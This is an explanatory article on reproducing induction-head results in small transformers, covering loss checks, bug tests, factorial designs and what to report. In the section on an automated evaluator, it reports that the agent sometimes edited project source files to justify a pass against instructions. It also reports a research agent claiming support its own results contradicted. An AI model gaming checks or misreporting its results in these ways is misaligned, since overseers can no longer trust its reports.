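| 5. Does it appear after more training? | The first run was too short. | A delay is ruled out only up to the new limit. |
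| 6. Does it appear after a change to a guessed setting? | The old value prevented or delayed it. | That change alone isn't enough. Try other settings and combinations. |

If none of five seeds forms the head in the fourth check, the settings could still produce it in up to 45 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten failures lower that limit to 26 per cent.

### Checking the loss and the measuring code

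A much higher loss than the paper reports suggests that training went wrong, perhaps because of the learning rate or a missing residual connection. A much lower loss may mean that the causal mask is missing. The reproduction's loss and the paper's are comparable only if they use the same unit. A loss of 3.6 per token is 0.8 per character if the tokens average 4.5 characters, so a character model with a loss of 1.5 predicts the text much less well than that token model.

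Even a close match in final validation loss doesn't show when the induction heads emerged. Aoyama and colleagues found that this loss doesn't simply rise or fall with the point at which the heads emerge.

The reproducer needs to test the measuring code on a case where it should find the pattern and on one where it shouldn't. For the first, they can write an attention pattern by hand that puts all its weight on the induction target, which should score 1, and then run the code on a public model with known induction heads. The search has to cover every layer because the heads' location varies between models. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models. In five- and six-layer models with feed-forward layers, more of them were in the second-to-last layer, and in models with 24 or 40 layers, most were in the first half.

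A model with random weights can serve as the second test. Jacopin ran his rhyme-steering experiment on a Gemma model with random weights and on one whose trained weights he had shuffled. The intervention raised the injected word's probability at most 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with shuffled weights, compared with almost 10 million-fold in the trained model. Three of his seven pairings of model and transcoder showed increases smaller than 99-fold, although they used different models from the control. Without such a test, a method can seem to explain a network that has learned nothing. *Position* cites earlier findings that sparse autoencoders (networks that split a model's activity into features) and saliency maps (pictures of which inputs matter) give plausible interpretations of untrained networks.

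### Telling a bug from a setting

A setting is a choice that another competent researcher might make differently, while a bug makes the code compute something its author didn't intend. To tell them apart, the reproducer can load the same weights into both implementations and run them on the same text. If the logits differ by more than rounding error, the cause is a bug or a difference in architecture. If the logits agree but the two programs still train different models, the cause is in the data, the initial weights or the training procedure. When Jacopin checked his transcoder code against an independent implementation, all 90 features he compared matched to within a relative error of about one in a million.

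Simple checks can reveal some bugs. Every row of an attention pattern must sum to one. In a causal model, changing the last token must not change any earlier prediction. Before training, a model with small initial weights should have a loss close to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is 3.26 for 26 letters and 10.82 for 50,257 tokens.

The matrix-reordering bug in the 2021 framework paper was harder to notice because the faulty result looked right. In the correction notice from Elhage and colleagues, Chris Olah suggests that the programmer may have applied a rule about eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm. Two small matrices are enough to expose the mistake:

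A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [1 0; 0 0]

AB = [0 0; 0 0], BA = [0 1; 0 0]

AB and BA both have a trace of 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but the norm of AB is 0 and the norm of BA is 1.

The faulty calculation measured how much a head's queries came from the subspace into which the previous-token head had moved data, instead of the general strength of the links between heads. An induction head's queries should come from that subspace, so the diagram showed a strong link where the team expected one and filtered out other kinds. The corrected version restored those other links. According to the notice, the bug affected no other diagram. Someone who retrained the model and computed the norm correctly could have found the extra links and wrongly blamed a training setting.

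Two analyses of the same weights can also give different results even if neither has a bug. Patching, for example, replaces part of a model's activity with activity from another run. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that the results depend on choices such as how researchers corrupt the input, which tokens they corrupt, how large a window they patch and which metric they use.

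Finding different heads isn't necessarily a failure either. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba, a type of language model that carries a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens. Mamba-2 groups channels that share a gate into heads. They found two sets of heads whose removal had at least comparable effects on the loss, though the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. The effect also depended on what they changed. Altering the gate's input moved the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the output of the same heads moved it by 1.5 to 7.3. Attention heads may behave differently, but a reproducer who finds unfamiliar heads should test what they do before recording a failure.

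### A missing induction head

Suppose a paper reports that a two-layer attention-only model trained on web text has an induction head with a prefix-matching score of 0.7. The paper omits the sequence length, batch size and number of updates, and the weights are not public. The reproducer guesses a sequence length of 16, a batch size of 16 and 5,000 updates, and the best head scores 0.08. These scores are invented, but they follow the pattern Aoyama and colleagues found.

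The test uses a random block of eight tokens shown twice, the longest that fits in the model's 16-token sequences. The model scores about 0.08, the same as evenly spread attention, so it shows no sign of induction. Its loss is also higher than the paper reports. The short sequence length may be the cause, since a model that can read at most 15 earlier tokens should predict worse than one that can read hundreds. The measuring code finds induction heads in GPT-2 on the same eight-token test, so neither the code nor the short test explains the low score. Four more seeds also score about 0.08, so the result isn't specific to the first seed.

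Before retraining with other settings, the reproducer can check which part of the circuit is missing. Singh and colleagues divide induction into five computations, and the reproducer can test for each one.

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token. Its average attention there should be high.
2. The head copies that token into the residual stream. A simple classifier should be able to read the token from the head's output.
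3. A second-layer head takes its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream. Removing the first-layer head's contribution from the keys alone should disrupt its attention.
4. The query matches the key that encodes the same token. The score at the target should exceed the others.
5. The second-layer head copies the token it attends to. If the reproducer forces its attention onto the target, that token's logit should rise.

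If only the first computation is missing, the position encoding or head dimension is a likely cause. If all five are missing, as in this case, the model probably didn't learn induction because doing so would have reduced the training loss too little or because training was too short.

The reproducer next trains the same model for 50,000 updates and gets a score of 0.09. Going back to 5,000 updates and increasing the sequence length to 128 also gives 0.09. The head appears when the reproducer combines 50,000 updates with a sequence length of 128.

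| Sequence length | 5,000 updates | 50,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Aoyama and colleagues' results explain all four cells. Their models formed no induction head at a length of 16, even after about 3.9 million updates. At a length of 128, their formula predicts that the rise starts at about 10,200 updates.

The reproducer has found settings that work, but they may not be the original ones. A length of 256 or 1,024 would probably also have produced a head. Because the search stopped at the first success, the reproducer should confirm the score with new seeds.

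### One change at a time or several together

Changing one setting at a time would have missed the head. Each change alone raised the score by 0.01, so someone who expected the effects to add up would have predicted 0.10 for both together. The size of the interaction is the effect of sequence length in the long runs minus its effect in the short ones:

(0.66 − 0.09) − (0.09 − 0.08) = 0.56

A factorial design trains every combination of the chosen values, including the one that changing one setting at a time leaves out. For two settings with two values each, it takes four configurations instead of three, or 20 runs instead of 15 with five seeds each. If the learning rate is constant after warm-up, a 50,000-update run also produces the 5,000-update model, so both designs need only ten runs. The factorial design's only extra training is then continuing five of those runs from 5,000 to 50,000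 updates. If the learning rate instead decays over the planned length of the run, the short and long models need separate runs.

The cost rises quickly with more settings. The table assumes two values for each setting and five seeds per configuration.

| Settings | Runs, one change at a time | Runs, full factorial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 80 |
| 6 | 35 | 320 |

A factorial design needs fewer seeds per configuration, because every run contributes to the estimate for every setting. With four settings and one seed each, eight of the 16 runs have each value of a given setting. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the standard error of that setting's average effect is

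s × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.50s

Changing one of the four settings at a time, with five seeds per configuration, takes 25 runs and estimates each effect with a standard error of s × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 0.63s, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. Eight well-chosen combinations of settings can also estimate the four average effects, but they can't separate all the interactions. These calculations assume that scores vary equally across seeds in every configuration, an assumption that failed badly in Babariya's experiments with residual connections. An average can also hide how much one setting's effect depends on another. In the worked case, longer sequences raise the score by 0.29 on average but have almost no effect in the short runs.

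Even well-funded teams avoid full grids. Aoyama and colleagues varied batch size and sequence length separately because a full grid would have taken a lot of compute. If each value was double the one before, they trained 17 models instead of 80. Those 17 can't show whether the effect of batch size depends on sequence length, and the formula assumes that the proportional effect doesn't. Jiang and Zhang planned a six-factor grid of 12,096 cells and evaluated half of it, but their cells were measurements on four models that were already trained. Training 12,096 small transformers at ten minutes each would take 84 days.

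An approach that needs fewer runs is to start from a published recipe known to produce the head, then change one setting at a time towards the failed guess. In the worked case, the recipe uses sequences of length 128 and 50,000 updates. Shortening either the sequences or the training removes the head, so three configurations are enough to show that both matter. This approach has the opposite weakness, because it misses settings that do harm only when both are wrong.

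Whichever design the reproducer uses, they should first test the settings that can eliminate the pattern. For an induction head, these include the number of layers, the causal mask, which tokens count in the loss, how often the data repeat, and the sequence length, as well as the residual connection if each layer has only one head. A wrong embedding size, number of heads or tokenizer is more likely to blur the pattern, split it between heads or change how large it appears, so the reproducer can usually test these later.

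### What an automated evaluator found

The February 2026 study by Bai and colleagues gives some idea of how often code causes problems. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic. It reads a project's plan, code and report, and executes the code. A fresh session then repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent compares the results, allowing a difference of 5 per cent.

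Most of the evidence concerns research by AI agents. In ten of their 20 projects, the agents tried to repeat known findings, including ones about induction heads and modular addition. The other ten were open-ended investigations.

Execution errors accounted for much of the study's reproducibility failure rate of over 90 per cent. The checks on execution failed 60 per cent of the time on average, and failures to repeat the results were less common. Typical causes of execution errors were missing packages, models that wouldn't load, changes in library interfaces, and arrays of the wrong shape, especially in code that handled attention heads or the residual stream. The execution checks also covered whether the code was correct, redundant and relevant to the project's goal, and agents often fixed an early error later in the notebook, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't mean that most of the code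 wouldn't run.

Some conclusions also contradicted the results. One agent declared strong support for its hypothesis about a circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. None of the agents' projects passed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty, compared with 60 per cent of the human-written ones.

Three of the study's authors applied the same checklists by hand, one to each project. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. It agreed with the authors more than 80 per cent of the time, while versions that couldn't run the code agreed only about 45 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that running code exposes problems that reading misses, though outside judges would have made the test stronger. MechEvalAgent also needed supervision, because in early trials it sometimes edited a project's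 source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

The study's paper correctly describes the induction task in one place as predicting B after "A B … A", but a table wrongly describes it as explaining why recently seen tokens become less likely, which is nearly the opposite. Someone who relied on the table to reproduce the result would look for the wrong kind of attention head.

### What to report

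The model details section of the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues is better than many. It gives the number of layers, the number and dimension of the heads, the sequence length and the unusual position encoding, and it refers to another paper for the dataset. It leaves out the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, number of updates and seed, so a reader could build the same architecture but would have to guess how to train it.

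The list below is close to the minimum for retraining a small transformer. The entries describe an invented model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | first 102.4 million tokens of a named version of C4, seen once |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2 tokenizer cut to 5,000 tokens, rare words split further, no start token |
| Size | 2 layers, embedding size 256, 8 heads of dimension 32, no feed-forward layers |
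| Wiring | residual connection around each layer, layer normalisation before each layer and before the unembedding, causal mask, no biases |
| Positions | learned vectors for 128 positions, added to the embeddings |
| Parameters | 3,118,592, with separate embedding and unembedding tables |
| Initial weights | normal distribution, standard deviation 0.02 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 0.01, other values at the library's defaults, no dropout |
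| Schedule | warm-up over 500 updates, then constant |
| Length of training | sequence length 128, effective batch size 16, 50,000 updates |
| Loss | every token counts equally; final value on held-out text |
| Seeds | 0 to 9, each setting both the initial weights and the data order |
| Measurement | best second-layer head on 100 random blocks of 50 tokens, each shown twice |
| Software | library versions and the exact version of the code |
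| Results | the score for every seed, including runs that failed |

The exact parameter count lets a reader check much of the architecture before training. In this example, the attention matrices have 524,288 parameters, the two token tables 2,560,000, the position vectors 32,768 and the normalisation layers 1,536. If the reader's total is different, they have misread something. A reproducer should use the same list and mark each value as reported, found in the code or guessed.

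A partial reproduction needs careful wording. Jacopin had described an earlier experiment as replicating Anthropic's result on rhyme planning because the intervention worked at only one position. His 2026 paper splits the original result into three claims: the effect is concentrated at one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there. He sums up the outcome as "We reproduce Figure 13's shape, not its mechanism," since he recovered only the first claim.

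He also checked the recovered claim by injecting random features into Gemma. In all ten trials, each feature had its greatest effect on its own preferred word at the final position. The location of the effect is therefore weak evidence about rhyming, although the rhyme feature's effect was far larger. He reports absolute probabilities as well as ratios, because one word's probability was still only 0.0000045 after a 157-fold increase. One table lists every difference between his protocol and Anthropic's, so readers can see which might explain the claims he did not recover.

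For the missing induction head, a suitable report might read, "Nine of ten models formed a second-layer head with a prefix-matching score above 0.5. Removing it raised the loss by 40 per cent of the increase seen in the original. We reproduced the attention pattern but not the size of the ablation effect. We guessed the sequence length (128) and the number of updates (50,000). Models trained on sequences of 16 tokens formed no such head." Reporting only a success or a failure would omit either the smaller ablation effect or the nine heads that formed.

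### How much retraining a claim needs

*Position*, published in June 2026, objects that most circuit analysis covers a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so readers can't tell whether the circuit exists in another seed or earlier in training. It argues that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an accident of one model if another training run would use a different neuron. It also describes a finding whose interpretation changed when researchers studied training. Neurons that respond to a single class of input once looked like promising units of explanation, but later research found that they harmed performance and were left over from early training. This would have been hard to show by analyzing only the finished network.

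*Position* concedes that explaining why one model gave a particular output has some use, for example in product assurance and compliance, but calls it fundamentally limited as science. This undervalues claims about a particular model, which a retrained copy can't overturn. The paper itself draws a similar distinction when it discusses tracing behaviour back to training data. It separates the question of what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and retrained from the question of how each example affected one finished model.

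The other difficulty is the cost of retraining, which the paper doesn't address. It answers four other objections: that engineering success is enough, that networks are too complex for theory, that AI could automate the research, and that safety work can't wait. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens takes about 41,000 times as much compute as one of Aoyama and colleagues' models with 50 million parameters and 1 billion tokens. Public checkpoints let researchers study how such a model developed without paying to train it, but checkpoints from one run can't show how much the seed matters.

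Researchers studying large models can therefore reasonably analyse one released model and limit their claim to it, provided the evidence includes interventions on that model. Analysing only one model is harder to justify for a two-layer transformer, because training ten seeds at ten minutes a run takes less than two hours. An author who wants to make claims about transformers in general should train all ten.
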